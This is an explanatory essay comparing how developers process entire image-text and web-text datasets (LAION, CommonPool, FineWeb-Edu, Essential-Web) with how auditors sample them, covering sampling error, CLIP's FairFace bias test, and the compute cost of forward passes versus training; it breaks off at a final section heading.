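# Large datasets in training and in auditing: why developers use everything and auditors take samples

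## How developers and auditors treat the same dataset

An image-text dataset is a very large list of pictures from the web, each paired with text from the same page. The text is usually alt-text, the description a web page attaches to an image for people who cannot see it. Developers train models on these image-text pairs to search photographs by description, sort images into categories, or generate pictures on request.

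OpenAI collected 400 million image-text pairs for CLIP, a model it released in 2021, but did not release the dataset. LAION, a German non-profit, then published an open dataset of the same size, LAION-400M, and later a larger one whose English part, LAION-2B-en, holds 2.32 billion pairs. Each row in the LAION files gives an image's web address rather than the image itself, along with its text, height and width, licence, a tag for content unsafe for work, and a score for how well the text and image match. Hand-labelled datasets are much smaller. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) put two well-known ones at about 100,000 training photographs each. Four years later, *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) extended pre-training to 100 billion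 examples.

### What training does with the pairs

CLIP learns to match pictures with their texts. In the forward pass of each training step, two networks turn every picture and every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs into a list of numbers. The computer then compares each picture with each text in the batch, about 1.07 billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. The backward pass works out how to change the model's weights so that the real pairs score as more alike and the false ones as less alike. One pass through all 400 million pairs, called an epoch, takes about 12,200 batches, and Radford and colleagues trained every version of CLIP for 32 epochs.

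This training method doesn't require anyone to look at the pictures. Radford and colleagues count that among its strengths, since text already on the web replaces labels that people would otherwise have to write. In an audit, however, a person or another model has to decide whether a picture shows a woman or whether a caption is hateful. This partly explains why developers and auditors treat the same data so differently, even without considering their motives.

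### Checking the data and checking the model

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) define an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with accountability as the aim. A company's own team can qualify if it is independent enough of the engineers who built the system. The paper's survey of academic audit work from 2018 to 2022 separates audits of data from audits of products, models and algorithms because the methods tend to differ.

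A dataset audit checks what the dataset contains, for example what share of its images are pornographic. In a model audit, the auditor gives a trained model inputs and records the outputs, and does not need to see the training data. The inputs often come from a probe set, a separate collection of test material.

Auditing a dataset cannot replace auditing the model trained on it, or vice versa. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on the architecture, the learning algorithm and the settings. An auditor who has only the data often cannot predict how the finished model will behave. Querying the model, which Cen and Alur compare to crash-testing a car, shows how it behaves on the inputs the auditor thinks to try. It reveals nothing about the developers' reasoning or how much care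 they took. Some problems, such as the inclusion of a private photograph, exist in the dataset whatever a model later does with it.

Dataset audits sometimes have consequences. The makers of 80 Million Tiny Images, an older computer-vision dataset, withdrew it after an audit. But most companies do not disclose their training data, so outsiders examine open datasets such as LAION's and try to generalise to the closed ones. They seldom examine even the open datasets in full. According to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), earlier analyses of that dataset mostly covered a subset of it, or only the text. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes systematically searching training data for harmful examples as challenging at scale.

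### The complaint of June 2023

In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, under the heading "Dataset sub-sampling: Only for ethics checks?", Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) object to large companies using only samples when they audit their own data and models. They write that these companies treat scale as a virtue when training a product but as an impediment when checking for bias, "despite the abundant resources at their disposal".

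Birhane and colleagues use CLIP as their example. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs, then tested it for racial bias with FairFace, a collection of 108,501 photographs of faces. FairFace is 0.027% of the size of the training dataset, and one of the tests used only 10,000 of its photographs, or 0.0025%. FairFace is a separate test set, so these percentages compare sizes and are not sampling fractions. The test needed only forward passes, which Birhane and colleagues say take an order of magnitude less computation than training. They warn that ethics work below the highest standards risks becoming "ethics washing".

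The passage mixes claims about motive, cost and evidence, and one could be false while the others are true.

The claim about motive, that developers could examine more and choose not to, can only apply to organisations that have the computing power. Elsewhere in the same discussion, Birhane and colleagues describe outsiders who would check more if they could. Just downloading LAION-2B-en takes 6.2 terabytes of storage. Birhane and colleagues noticed an overwhelming number of screenshots in the dataset but could not estimate how many, partly because they lacked the computing power to go through all of it. They too worked from a sample, of 16 million captions, in their audit of hateful text. *Beyond Fairness Metrics* (2021) had made a similar point in a section titled "Too big to audit", which explains that outside auditors have to deal with privacy, storage and data management before they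 can access the data safely, and then need computers to analyse it.

So a small sample does not by itself show indifference, and it matters who took it. To show motive, a critic would need to know which checks a company considered and rejected, and a percentage can't show that. The paper's revised version, *Into the LAIONs Den* (November 2023), drops the passage on sub-sampling but keeps the one on outsiders' limited resources.

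The complaint is better supported when it concerns resources, at least for computation. Training sent every pair forward through CLIP 32 times, with a backward pass each time. Running the same model once over the same data needs only one forward pass per pair, so it takes less than a thirty-second of the computation. The comparison changes if people have to label items by hand, or if an outsider has to download all the images first. Birhane and colleagues also write that auditing and cleaning a large dataset takes more resources than assembling it. Both claims can be true, because a check can easily take more resources than assembling the dataset and far fewer than training a model on it.

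For most questions, a sample's value as evidence doesn't depend on its share of the whole, so for those questions the figures of 0.027% and 0.0025% don't count against OpenAI's test.

### Why the number matters and the fraction hardly does

Suppose an auditor wants to know what share of the pictures in a dataset show at least one person. The dataset has one million pairs, and the true share, which the auditor does not know, is 50%. The auditor draws 10,000 pairs at random and looks at every one. The sample size, n, is therefore 10,000, and the sampling fraction is 1%. This draw might include 5,040 pictures with people in them, and another might include 4,970. This variation between draws is sampling error, and it arises because the auditor looks at only some of the items.

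The standard error measures how large that scatter typically is. For a share p it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p at 0.5 and n at 10,000, the standard error is 0.005, or half a percentage point. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, here 0.98 points, to either side of the result. The method used to compute it captures the true value 95% of the time. An auditor who counts 5,040 pictures can therefore report 50.4%, with an interval from about 49.4% to 51.4%.

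The size of the dataset, N, appears nowhere in that formula. It enters through the finite-population correction, which allows for the fact that the auditor never draws the same pair twice. The university lecture *Sampling from Finite Populations* gives it for the variance, and for the standard error of a share it works out as

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ) × √( (N − n) / (N − 1) )

For a dataset of one million, the correction factor is 0.995, which reduces the margin from 0.980 percentage points to 0.975. For a dataset of one billion, the factor is 0.999995 and the margin stays at 0.980. The auditor's margin is therefore 0.005 percentage points wider for a dataset a thousand times larger.

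| Dataset size (N) | Sample size (n) | Sampling fraction | 95% margin at a rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1% | ±0.975 points |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 0.001% | ±0.980 points |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.1% | ±3.1 points |
| 1 billion | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | ±0.098 points |

The bottom two rows have the same sampling fraction, and one result is about 32 times as precise as the other.

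The correction starts to matter only when the sample is a sizeable share of the dataset. PEAS's *Finite Populations Corrections*, a guide for survey analysts, gives the reduction in standard error as 0.5% for a sample of one in a hundred, 5% for one in ten and about 30% for one in two. When the sample is the whole dataset (n = N), the correction factor is zero, so there is no sampling error.

Most people find it hard to believe that a small fraction of a population can give a reliable estimate. In *A Sample/Population Size Activity*, Smith (2004) asked 30 statistics students at the start of a course whether a reliable estimate needs at least 10% of the population, and 16 thought that seemed right. After an exercise in which they drew samples themselves, 22 firmly rejected the idea. Smith also points out that a few thousand coin flips give a good estimate of the chance of heads, even though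 the number of possible flips is unlimited.

A larger sample increases precision, but slowly, because halving the margin of error takes a sample four times as large and so four times the work. The statistician Gelman, in *How can a poll of only 1,004 Americans represent 260 million people*, gives a margin of 10 points for 100 respondents, 3 points for about 1,000 and 1.5 points for 4,000.

### When a small sample does show little

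A margin of one point is too wide to measure anything rare. If one pair in a million contains an illegal image, a random sample of 10,000 pairs will include none of them about 99 times in 100, and the auditor will learn almost nothing about whether the dataset contains illegal images. Estimates for small groups are also imprecise. If pictures of elderly women make up 1% of the sample, any statement about how the dataset portrays them rests on about 100 pictures, with a margin near 10 points.

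The arithmetic also holds only for a random sample. Gelman explains that real polls miss by more than the stated margin, partly because some people are more likely than others to end up in the survey. An auditor who takes the first 10,000 rows of a file, or the results of a keyword search, has the same problem and no formula for measuring it.

Birhane and colleagues warn against summary statistics from sub-samples of web data in general. LAION took its pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that link to one another, so the items are not independent, as textbook confidence intervals assume they are. The warning fits their own case, where they applied an estimate from LAION-400M to LAION-2B-en and found it too low. But it is too strong for a random sample from a fixed list. The randomness there comes from the draw, so similarity between items doesn't matter as long as the auditor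 picks them one at a time and not in blocks.

A larger sample reduces sampling error but not label error. Suppose the auditor uses a classifier that misses 10% of the pictures with people in them and wrongly finds people in 4% of the rest. If the true share of pictures with people is 50%, the classifier's estimate will be 47% on average. With 10,000 pairs, the interval runs from roughly 46% to 48%, which excludes the true value. A full pass over a billion pairs eliminates the sampling error, but the estimate is still 47%.

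Real classifiers make mistakes at roughly this rate. The LAION team's detector of unsafe images correctly classified 96.1% of a hand-labelled test set of 3,000 images. *Fairness is in the details* (Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes, 2025) argues that anyone who audits a set of face images by gender, age or ethnicity must account for the quality of those labels in the statistical tests, but auditors often don't know how good the labels are. *Into the LAIONs Den* acknowledges that its authors know of no research on how well their hate-speech classifier performs on different varieties of English.

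## LAION and CommonPool: developers run models over every item

To remove unsafe pictures from a training dataset, a developer has to decide whether each picture is unsafe, and an estimate of how common they are isn't enough. Developers of the large image-text datasets therefore ran classifiers over billions of pairs before anyone trained on them, even though the classifiers made mistakes. They collected that many pairs because they expected larger datasets to produce better models.

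### Why developers want more data

Researchers who train the same kind of model on datasets of different sizes often find that its error falls along a regular curve, which they call a scaling law. A common form is

E(D) = E∞ + a · D^(−b)

Here D is the number of training examples, E is the error on some test, and E∞ is the error that no amount of data would remove. Researchers find a and b by fitting the curve to experiments. Because D is raised to a power, each further improvement requires multiplying the amount of data. If b were 0.1, ten times the data would cut the removable part of the error by 21%, and halving that part would take 1,024 times the data.

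In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) give such laws as a reason for building their dataset, because a larger model with more computing power keeps improving only if the data doesn't run short. A year later, in *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of dataset size directly. They trained CLIP models on three LAION datasets, using the same number of pictures for each model, counting repeats. They measured the models' accuracy on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, without training them on the test's own examples.

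| Model | Pictures seen | 80 million pairs | 400 million pairs | 2.32 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (ViT-B/32) | 3 billion | 51.9% | 58.7% | 57.6% |
| Smaller (ViT-B/32) | 13 billion | 56.5% | 62.9% | 62.6% |
| Smaller (ViT-B/32) | 34 billion | – | 64.1% | 65.5% |
| Larger (ViT-L/14) | 13 billion | – | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Larger (ViT-L/14) | 34 billion | – | 73.9% | 75.4% |

Increasing the dataset from 80 million pairs to 400 million helped a lot. Increasing it again to 2.32 billion, nearly six times as many, gained about 1.5 points in the longest training runs and lost a point in the shortest. The likely reason is repetition. A training run of 3 billion pictures goes through the 400 million pairs seven or eight times and the 2.32 billion pairs little more than once. A run of 34 billion goes through the smaller dataset 85 times, and by then there is less left to learn from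 it. The larger dataset is therefore useful mainly to developers who can do the long run.

Larger datasets also contain more examples of rare things. If a beetle species appears in one pair in ten million, 400 million pairs contain about 40 pictures of it and 5.85 billion contain about 585. To get this coverage, OpenAI searched for pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). Most developers who copied CLIP relied on volume instead, and there is some evidence that this works. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* reports that scores on common, Western-centred tests had mostly levelled off at 100 billion examples, while scores on tests of cultural diversity were still rising.

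In its paper on ALIGN, a model trained on 1.8 billion image-text pairs, Google argued that scaling up the dataset avoids "heavy work on data curation and annotation". Birhane and colleagues quote the phrase in *Into the LAIONs Den*. The idea is that a wrong caption does little harm if enough others are right.

### The case against size

Birhane and colleagues call this the "scale beats noise" narrative and object to treating careful curation as a burden to escape. The averaging argument works for mistakes that point in different directions. If a few captions call a dog a cat and a few call a cat a dog, the correct captions outnumber them. But more data doesn't correct a bias that the mistakes share. If web pages tend to caption women by their looks and men by their jobs, a larger crawl contains more examples of the same tendency, just as a larger audit sample doesn't reduce label error.

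Birhane and colleagues also doubt that all the extra pairs are distinct, citing an estimate that nearly 30% of LAION-2B-en, about 700 million pairs, are duplicates. They also make a political objection, which accuracy figures cannot settle. Drawing on critical studies of technology, they argue that a commitment to scale serves market power and profit at the expense of informed consent and justice.

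Some developers have also challenged the ALIGN argument. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) set up a contest in which the model, training code and computing budget stay fixed and only the dataset changes. Everyone starts from CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion picture-text pairs, and chooses which to keep. The largest model in the contest reached 72.3% accuracy on ImageNet when trained on all 12.8 billion pairs, and 76.4% when trained on the 3.8 billion whose picture and text matched best. It reached 79.2% with a stricter selection of 1.4 billion, which also required the picture to resemble something in ImageNet. The same kind of model trained on LAION's 2.3 billion pairs, with the same computing budget, reached 73.1%.

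The stricter selection, for resemblance to ImageNet, helped on ImageNet as expected and also had the best average over the contest's 38 tests. When Gadre and colleagues tried random subsets, the larger subset always did better. So more data of the same quality helps, but discarding the worse part helps more. This gives developers a reason to collect as much as they can and then examine all of it.

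### How LAION chose its pairs

The LAION team extracted every image tag that had alt-text from Common Crawl's files on each web page. For LAION-400M, they downloaded the images, dropped those smaller than 5 kilobytes or with fewer than five characters of text, and removed duplicates with the same address and text. Then they ran OpenAI's released CLIP model on all the remaining images and their text.

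CLIP turns a picture and its text into two lists of numbers, which can be treated as directions in space. The CLIP similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when both point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The team dropped every pair that scored below 0.3, a cut-off they chose by looking at examples, and also used CLIP's output to filter out illegal material. This left 413 million pairs. The unsafe-content tag, which also comes from CLIP, marks fewer than 1% of them.

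LAION-5B followed the same plan on a larger scale. About 300 small rented computers downloaded pictures in batches of 10,000 links, and volunteers ran models on their own machines. A language detector sorted the texts into English, other languages and unclear. The cut-off was now 0.28 for English and 0.26 for everything else. The filtering removed about 90% of some 50 billion images, leaving 5.85 billion pairs: 2.32 billion in English, 2.26 billion in other languages and 1.27 billion with no clear language.

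LAION-2B-en has a slightly lower cut-off than LAION-400M (0.28 rather than 0.3), so the two datasets differ in strictness as well as size. This makes the accuracy figures above harder to interpret, along with Birhane and colleagues' finding that the larger dataset has more hateful captions. They name the looser cut-off as one possible cause. The similarity score is in every row of the files, so anyone could apply the 0.3 cut-off to LAION-2B-en and compare again.

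After the selection, the LAION team labelled the pairs they had kept. They used one classifier to score each picture for pornographic content, another to detect a wider range of disturbing material, such as violence and racist symbols, and a third to detect watermarks. They left most offensive pairs in the dataset and tagged them, partly so that researchers could study them. The first classifier tagged 3% of the pictures as pornographic.

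Schuhmann and colleagues ran a larger version of CLIP over all the LAION-5B pictures in a week on 32 Nvidia A100 processors, or about 5,400 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor working for one hour). Training a single CLIP model of that size on the much smaller LAION-400M took them about 35,000 GPU-hours.

Most of the computing in such a pass goes into turning pictures into CLIP's lists of numbers. The classifiers for unsafe content take those lists as their input, so once the lists exist, checking every picture for one more property takes little extra computing. The property has to be one that CLIP's numbers capture, and someone has to build and test a classifier for it. The same paper calls it infeasible to investigate all aspects of such a dataset thoroughly in a single publication. That is fair as a statement about human attention, but a non-profit was able to do the computing with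 donated machines.

### CommonPool, from 88 billion links to 12.8 billion pairs

Gadre and colleagues documented the building of CommonPool more fully, with a count at nearly every step.

| Step | Pairs remaining |
|---|---|
| Extract image links and alt-text from Common Crawl, 2014 to 2022, and remove exact repeats | 88 billion |
| Try to download a portion of them | 40 billion attempted |
| Keep the pictures that arrive | 16.8 billion |
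| Remove pairs with an unsafe picture or text | 13.6 billion |
| Remove near-copies of pictures in the contest's tests | 13.1 billion |
| Draw the final pool at random | 12.8 billion |

After downloading the 16.8 billion image-text pairs and before removing any, the team ran six models over them. Two versions of CLIP scored how well each image matched its text. A language model called Detoxify scored the text for toxic content such as insults, threats and obscenity, and a small classifier used CLIP's embeddings to score the image for sexual content. A fifth model compared each image with the test images, because a model trained on test images would get a misleadingly high score. The sixth detected faces, and the download software blurs the faces it detected.

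The CLIP scores removed nothing at this stage. The team published them with the pool and left contestants to choose their own cut-off.

The same team used samples to check whether their models worked. They set the cut-off for unsafe text by looking through a random subset of a million captions. For unsafe pictures, they compared their classifier with Google's commercial one on 40,000 random images and chose a cautious setting, at which theirs flagged 14.4% of the images and Google's 3.5%. They tested the face detector on 3,293 images. It missed at least one face in about 10% of the images with clearly visible faces, which matters for the later privacy audit of CommonPool.

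A sample is enough to measure an error rate, but the software can blur a face only after a full pass has found it.

### The tests that decided what counted as better

The LAION team judged their larger dataset by accuracy on ImageNet and its variants, average accuracy over 35 classification tasks, and retrieval, which is how often a model matches a caption to the right picture or a picture to the right caption. The DataComp contest ranks datasets by a similar average over 38 tasks. None of these headline scores measures whether a model treats groups of people differently.

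Schuhmann and colleagues warned against using models trained on LAION-5B in products without studying the models' biases. Gadre and colleagues ran two further tests on faces, found demographic biases in their models, and reported that some outside datasets that contestants might add can raise the risk of misclassifying people. But the face tests did not count toward the average used to rank contestants, so a contestant whose data selection worsened the results on those tests would not drop in the ranking.

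### Whom the CLIP filter keeps

A filter applied to every item can still keep some groups at higher rates than others, and for several years no one had measured how much this one did. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Who's in and who's out?*, using the smallest version of CommonPool, a random draw of 12.8 million pairs. They applied the filter in a standard form that keeps the best-matching 30%, or 3.84 million pairs, and then compared pass rates, the share of pairs mentioning or showing a given group that the filter kept.

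They could search the text of all 12.8 million pairs for specific words. Captions with "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "transgender" or "homosexual" passed much less often than captions with other identity words. Captions with "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time. Because English captions pass far more often than the 30% average, it is fairer to compare these words with each other than with that average.

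Hong and colleagues ran a language detector on 100,000 random texts. English made up 35.5% of the texts, and 48% of the English texts passed the filter, so English would be about 57% of what the filter keeps. Among the other languages, Spanish, Dutch, French and German had the highest pass rates, and languages that were already scarce tended to lose a larger share of their texts. Some of this is unsurprising because OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions. When the researchers looked only at English text, the gap between Western and non-Western countries shrank and sometimes vanished.

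Pictures were harder to audit, because CommonPool doesn't record who is in them. Hong and colleagues ran 100,000 pictures through Amazon's face-analysis service, which detected a single face in about 11,000 of them. It labelled 42% more of those faces male than female. After filtering, the surplus rose to 64%, because the pass rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for pictures labelled male. The 95% margin of error on that gap is about 1.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. A second method grouped faces by how close their CLIP embeddings were to those of portraits whose subjects had stated their own gender and race. It gave pass rates of 28% for men and 25% for women, a gap only slightly larger than its margin of error.

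Pictures labelled female passed more often than those labelled male below age 20, and less often above it. Hong and colleagues call the general pattern exclusion amplification, meaning that groups already scarce in the raw data lose the larger share. Their results on race don't fit this pattern well. Faces that the second method grouped as white made up 67% of the total but passed less often than those grouped as Black or Latino, and only those grouped as Asian had a lower pass rate.

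Hong and colleagues are cautious about what causes the differences in pass rates. The labels come from software with known errors, and some groups may appear more often on websites with poor alt-text, in which case even a perfectly fair matching score would drop them. The pass rates still describe what remains in the filtered data for a model to train on. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* also warns that quality filters such as CLIP can reduce the cultural diversity of even a very large dataset.

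The audit also found sexual text that two safety models had not caught when run over every item. Limits on a website-classification service restricted this part of the audit to 100,000 websites and about 400,000 pairs, of which 211 had sexually explicit text. At that rate, 12.8 billion pairs would include nearly 7 million with such text. Hong and colleagues give a 95% interval of 6.3 to 7.2 million, but the usual formula for a proportion gives roughly 5.8 to 7.7 million. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because they sampled whole websites rather than individual pairs and explicit pages cluster on the same sites, but the total is still in the millions.

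### Text corpora in 2025 and 2026

Developers of language models now do the same with text. To build FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 text dataset drawn from Common Crawl, developers used a large language model to rate a sample of pages for educational value, trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings, and used it to filter a far larger collection. The method suits full passes because the classifier needs much less compute than the large model to score each page.

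*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from the company Essential AI, is the most extensive public example of this practice. A classifier with half a billion parameters, trained on labels from a model 64 times its size, labelled all 23.6 billion documents in the dataset in twelve categories. The job took 512 AMD GPUs about a week, or roughly 90,000 GPU-hours, at about 73 documents per GPU per second. The categories cover subject, type of page, difficulty, quality and faults in the extracted text. None covers whether a document is hateful or how it portrays a group of people, though the same run could in principle have included such a label.

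*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares a classifier of half a billion parameters with one of 8 billion and reports that the small one had been rejecting valuable documents. Running the large one over the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours, so the developers built a cascade, in which filters that need less compute first reduce the number of documents the large classifier has to process. This cut the compute more than tenfold and kept about 95% of the relevant documents. Losing the other 5% hardly matters for training. An auditor could use the same method to search for harmful documents, but missing 5% of those would matter much more.

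Other papers report running models over every item but don't state the cost. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes assigning three quality scores to each of 7.75 billion web documents and placing each document by its highest score, so it needs a favourable score from only one classifier.

Newer evidence from text mostly agrees with DataComp on quality versus quantity. Essential AI trained a model on 320 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) from DCLM-baseline, a general web dataset of 3.6 trillion tokens, then trained copies of it on 80 billion more tokens from different sources. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, the copy that continued with the general dataset scored 4.8%. A copy that switched to 29 billion tokens of mathematics, selected using the new labels and repeated as needed, scored 21.3%, and one that switched to a rival mathematics dataset of 32 billion tokens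 scored 26.4%. These results cover only mathematics. *Essential-Web v1.0* also notes that datasets ranked by a general quality score do well on broad language tests but lag in mathematics and code, so which data counts as high quality depends on what the developer plans to test.

Developers can use more data and filter it better at the same time. The AliceAI developers doubled their raw corpus while improving their filters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sorting documents into twenty quality tiers and setting how often training repeats each tier, which is a more gradual rule than keeping or dropping each document. This method requires a score for every document and a classifier that ranks documents well across the whole quality range.

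When developers publish such scores, outsiders can use them. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), a study of which websites a crawler should visit, ran its own classifiers on 224 files, about 0.25% of one Common Crawl release. For questions about the whole crawl, it used quality labels that others had computed for every page. Those labels would not help a researcher studying hateful text, who would be limited to running a classifier on a similarly small sample.

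## CLIP: 400 million training pairs and a bias check on 10,000 faces

In 2021 OpenAI tested its CLIP model for bias by running it on photographs of faces and counting how often it gave them insulting labels. Radford and colleagues reported the results in the paper that introduced the model. The test audited the model but did not examine the 400 million training pairs. CLIP is now old enough that its error rates are mostly of historical interest, but Birhane and colleagues used this test as their example of a company that examines too little.

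### The faces and the labels

CLIP can sort pictures into any categories a user chooses. The user writes a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat", and CLIP assigns each picture to the text that matches it best. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no training examples of the categories. CLIP always picks one of the texts, even when none of them fits.

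The faces came from *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019), a dataset designed to correct the dominance of white faces in earlier collections. The researchers took most of the photographs from YFCC100M, a public collection of 100 million Flickr pictures, and sorted them into seven race groups, two genders and nine age groups. Three crowd workers judged each face, and the researchers kept a label if at least two agreed. If all three disagreed, three more people judged the face, and the researchers discarded the picture if there was still no agreement. They then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand the pictures where its predictions differed from the workers' judgments. The labels therefore record how a face looked to strangers, since the people in the photographs did not describe themselves.

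OpenAI ran CLIP on 10,000 of these photographs with 21 possible labels to see whether it gave offensive labels to some groups more often than others. Fourteen labels combined a race group with a gender, such as "black female". The other seven were inappropriate for any photograph of a face: "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". Birhane and colleagues recount a known precedent from 2015, when Google's photo app labelled pictures of two Black friends as gorillas.

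| FairFace race group | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP gave one of the four non-human labels to 4.9% of all the faces, with a confidence interval of 4.6% to 5.4%. For Black faces the interval was 12.6% to 16.4%, and the rate for every other group was below 8%. CLIP gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of the men's faces and 9.8% of the women's. Radford and colleagues published no intervals for those two rates.

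White faces have the highest rate in the crime-related column, which a reader might not expect. Forced choice may explain part of this. In a separate test, zero-shot CLIP identified the race of white faces correctly 58.3% of the time, against 91.3% for all the other groups together. Captions on the web seldom mention that someone is white, so "white male" may be a weak match for a picture of a white man, and a wrong label could more easily score higher. If so, the column measures both what CLIP associates with crime and how well the correct labels work.

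Children had the worst results. About 14% of people under 20 got a non-human label. About 18% got a crime-related label, compared with about 12% of people aged 20 to 60. The researchers then added a "child" label and ran the test again. The combined rate of crime-related and non-human labels fell from 35.0% to 4.3% for ages 3 to 9, and from 29.5% to 14.7% for ages 10 to 19. The rate changed by 1.3 percentage points or less for every adult age group.

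Adding one word to the list of labels changed a result by 30 percentage points. Sampling error in a test of this size could not plausibly explain that change, and a test on ten million faces with the original 21 labels would have reproduced the 35%. Radford and colleagues also concluded that results depend on class design, their term for the choice of categories and their wording. Class design matters more for CLIP than for older classifiers because any user can invent the categories.

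Besides the 10,000 faces, the researchers tested CLIP on photographs of members of the US Congress. They used 300 occupations as labels and recorded every label above a minimum probability. With the minimum at 4%, the top labels for both sexes were "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. The researchers also used a second list, which combined the labels that three commercial image services had returned for the same photographs. With this list, CLIP attached words about hair and appearance to women more often than to men.

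Radford and colleagues at OpenAI call the tests preliminary and limited in scope, and warn that a good score can do harm if a company uses it to justify deploying facial recognition. *Evaluating CLIP*, a 2021 follow-up from OpenAI by Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, identifies the tested model as ViT-L/14, the largest of the CLIP models built on the Vision Transformer design. It also argues that developers should stop calling a model "better" merely because it is more accurate.

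Other researchers soon reused the test in *Mind the Gap* (2022), a study of how CLIP arranges the lists of numbers that represent pictures and texts. They applied it to a smaller CLIP model and FairFace's whole evaluation set of 10,954 photographs. CLIP's lists for pictures and its lists for texts occupy separate regions. They report that moving these regions slightly further apart reduced offensive labels for every race group, with almost no loss of accuracy, but moving them too far in either direction made one or the other kind of offensive label more common. The rates in OpenAI's table therefore depend on the exact distance between the regions as well as on the list of labels.

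### What a forward pass costs

As part of their complaint, Birhane and colleagues claim that running the model takes "an order of magnitude" less computation than training it. The standard way to check such a claim is to count arithmetic operations.

A layer of a neural network multiplies a list of inputs by a grid of weights. If the list has 1,000 numbers and the layer produces 1,000 outputs, the grid has a million weights. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass through the layer takes about two million operations for each token. In the image half of ViT-L/14, a token is a small square of the image.

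Training adds a backward pass, which makes two further calculations of the same size. One works out how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, which the layer before it needs for its own calculation. The other works out how the error would change if the weights changed, which tells the training software how to adjust them. Each takes another two million operations. For a network with N parameters (its weights, near enough), the count per token is

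forward: 2N  backward: 4N  training: 6N

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used this rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) to compare language models of different sizes. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) applies it to current language models, and *TESSERA v2* (2026) derives it again for a model of the Earth's surface.

So training on an item takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it once. The multiple varies somewhat with the network's design. Epoch AI's *backward forward FLOP ratio* puts the backward pass at one to three times the computation of the forward pass, and usually close to two, so training takes two to four times as much computation per item. CLIP was probably near the top of that range because Radford and colleagues saved memory with gradient checkpointing, which discards intermediate results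 and recalculates them during the backward pass. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) explains that this repeats a forward pass, so each item would take the computation of about four forward passes, still well below ten.

But training goes through the data more than once. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the total as

training compute = forward pass × 3 × epochs × examples

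CLIP trained for 32 epochs, each taking as much computation as three forward passes over the whole dataset, or four if checkpointing was used. One forward pass over all 400 million pairs would therefore take about 1% of the training computation, or 0.8% with checkpointing. Running the model on 10,000 pictures takes about a quarter of a millionth of the training computation.

Training also took far more machine time than the bias check would have needed. OpenAI trained its largest Vision Transformer for 12 days on 256 Nvidia V100 processors. At the same speed, those processors could have run the finished model over the full training dataset in three hours, and one processor could have handled the 10,000 faces in a little over a minute. The actual time for the faces was probably shorter, because CLIP needed to process the test's 21 label texts only once, not again for each face.

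Birhane and colleagues were therefore wrong about the ratio, and the error weakened their own argument. Ten times is too high for a single item and far too low for the whole of training. OpenAI clearly had enough compute to run more forward passes.

Operation counts don't translate exactly into hours. Epoch AI suggests assuming that training uses 30% to 40% of a processor's theoretical speed, and a full pass might use less if the processors have to wait for pictures to load from disk. The estimate implies 1.9 processor-hours per million pairs on V100s, which is at least realistic given that the LAION team's pass over LAION-5B took about 0.9 per million pictures on the newer A100s.

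### Why the same pass can be dearer for a language model

The 1% figure depends on CLIP's 32 epochs. Developers of large language models often go through most of their text about once, and then a full pass looks much less of a bargain. If the items are of similar length, the cost of any check as a share of training compute is roughly

share = 1/3 × (1 / epochs) × (parameters of the checking model / parameters of the trained model) × (items checked / items in the training dataset)

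| Check | Share of training compute |
|---|---|
| CLIP on 10,000 pictures | 0.000026% |
| CLIP on all 400 million training pairs | 1.0% |
| A language model on all its training text, after one epoch | 33% |
| A classifier with 0.5 billion parameters on all the training text of a model with 70 billion, after one epoch | 0.24% |

A third of the training compute is a lot to use on a check, but in practice few developers would need that much. A classifier that recognises insults or sexual content can be far smaller than the model in training. With half a billion parameters, the size Essential AI used to label its web documents, it would need a quarter of one percent of the training compute. Harder questions take more. To decide whether a passage demeans a group by implication, an auditor may want a large model with a page of instructions, which the model would have to process along with every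 passage.

This formula directly uses the number of items checked divided by the size of the training dataset. Cost rises in proportion to that ratio, but precision doesn't.

### Storage and human time

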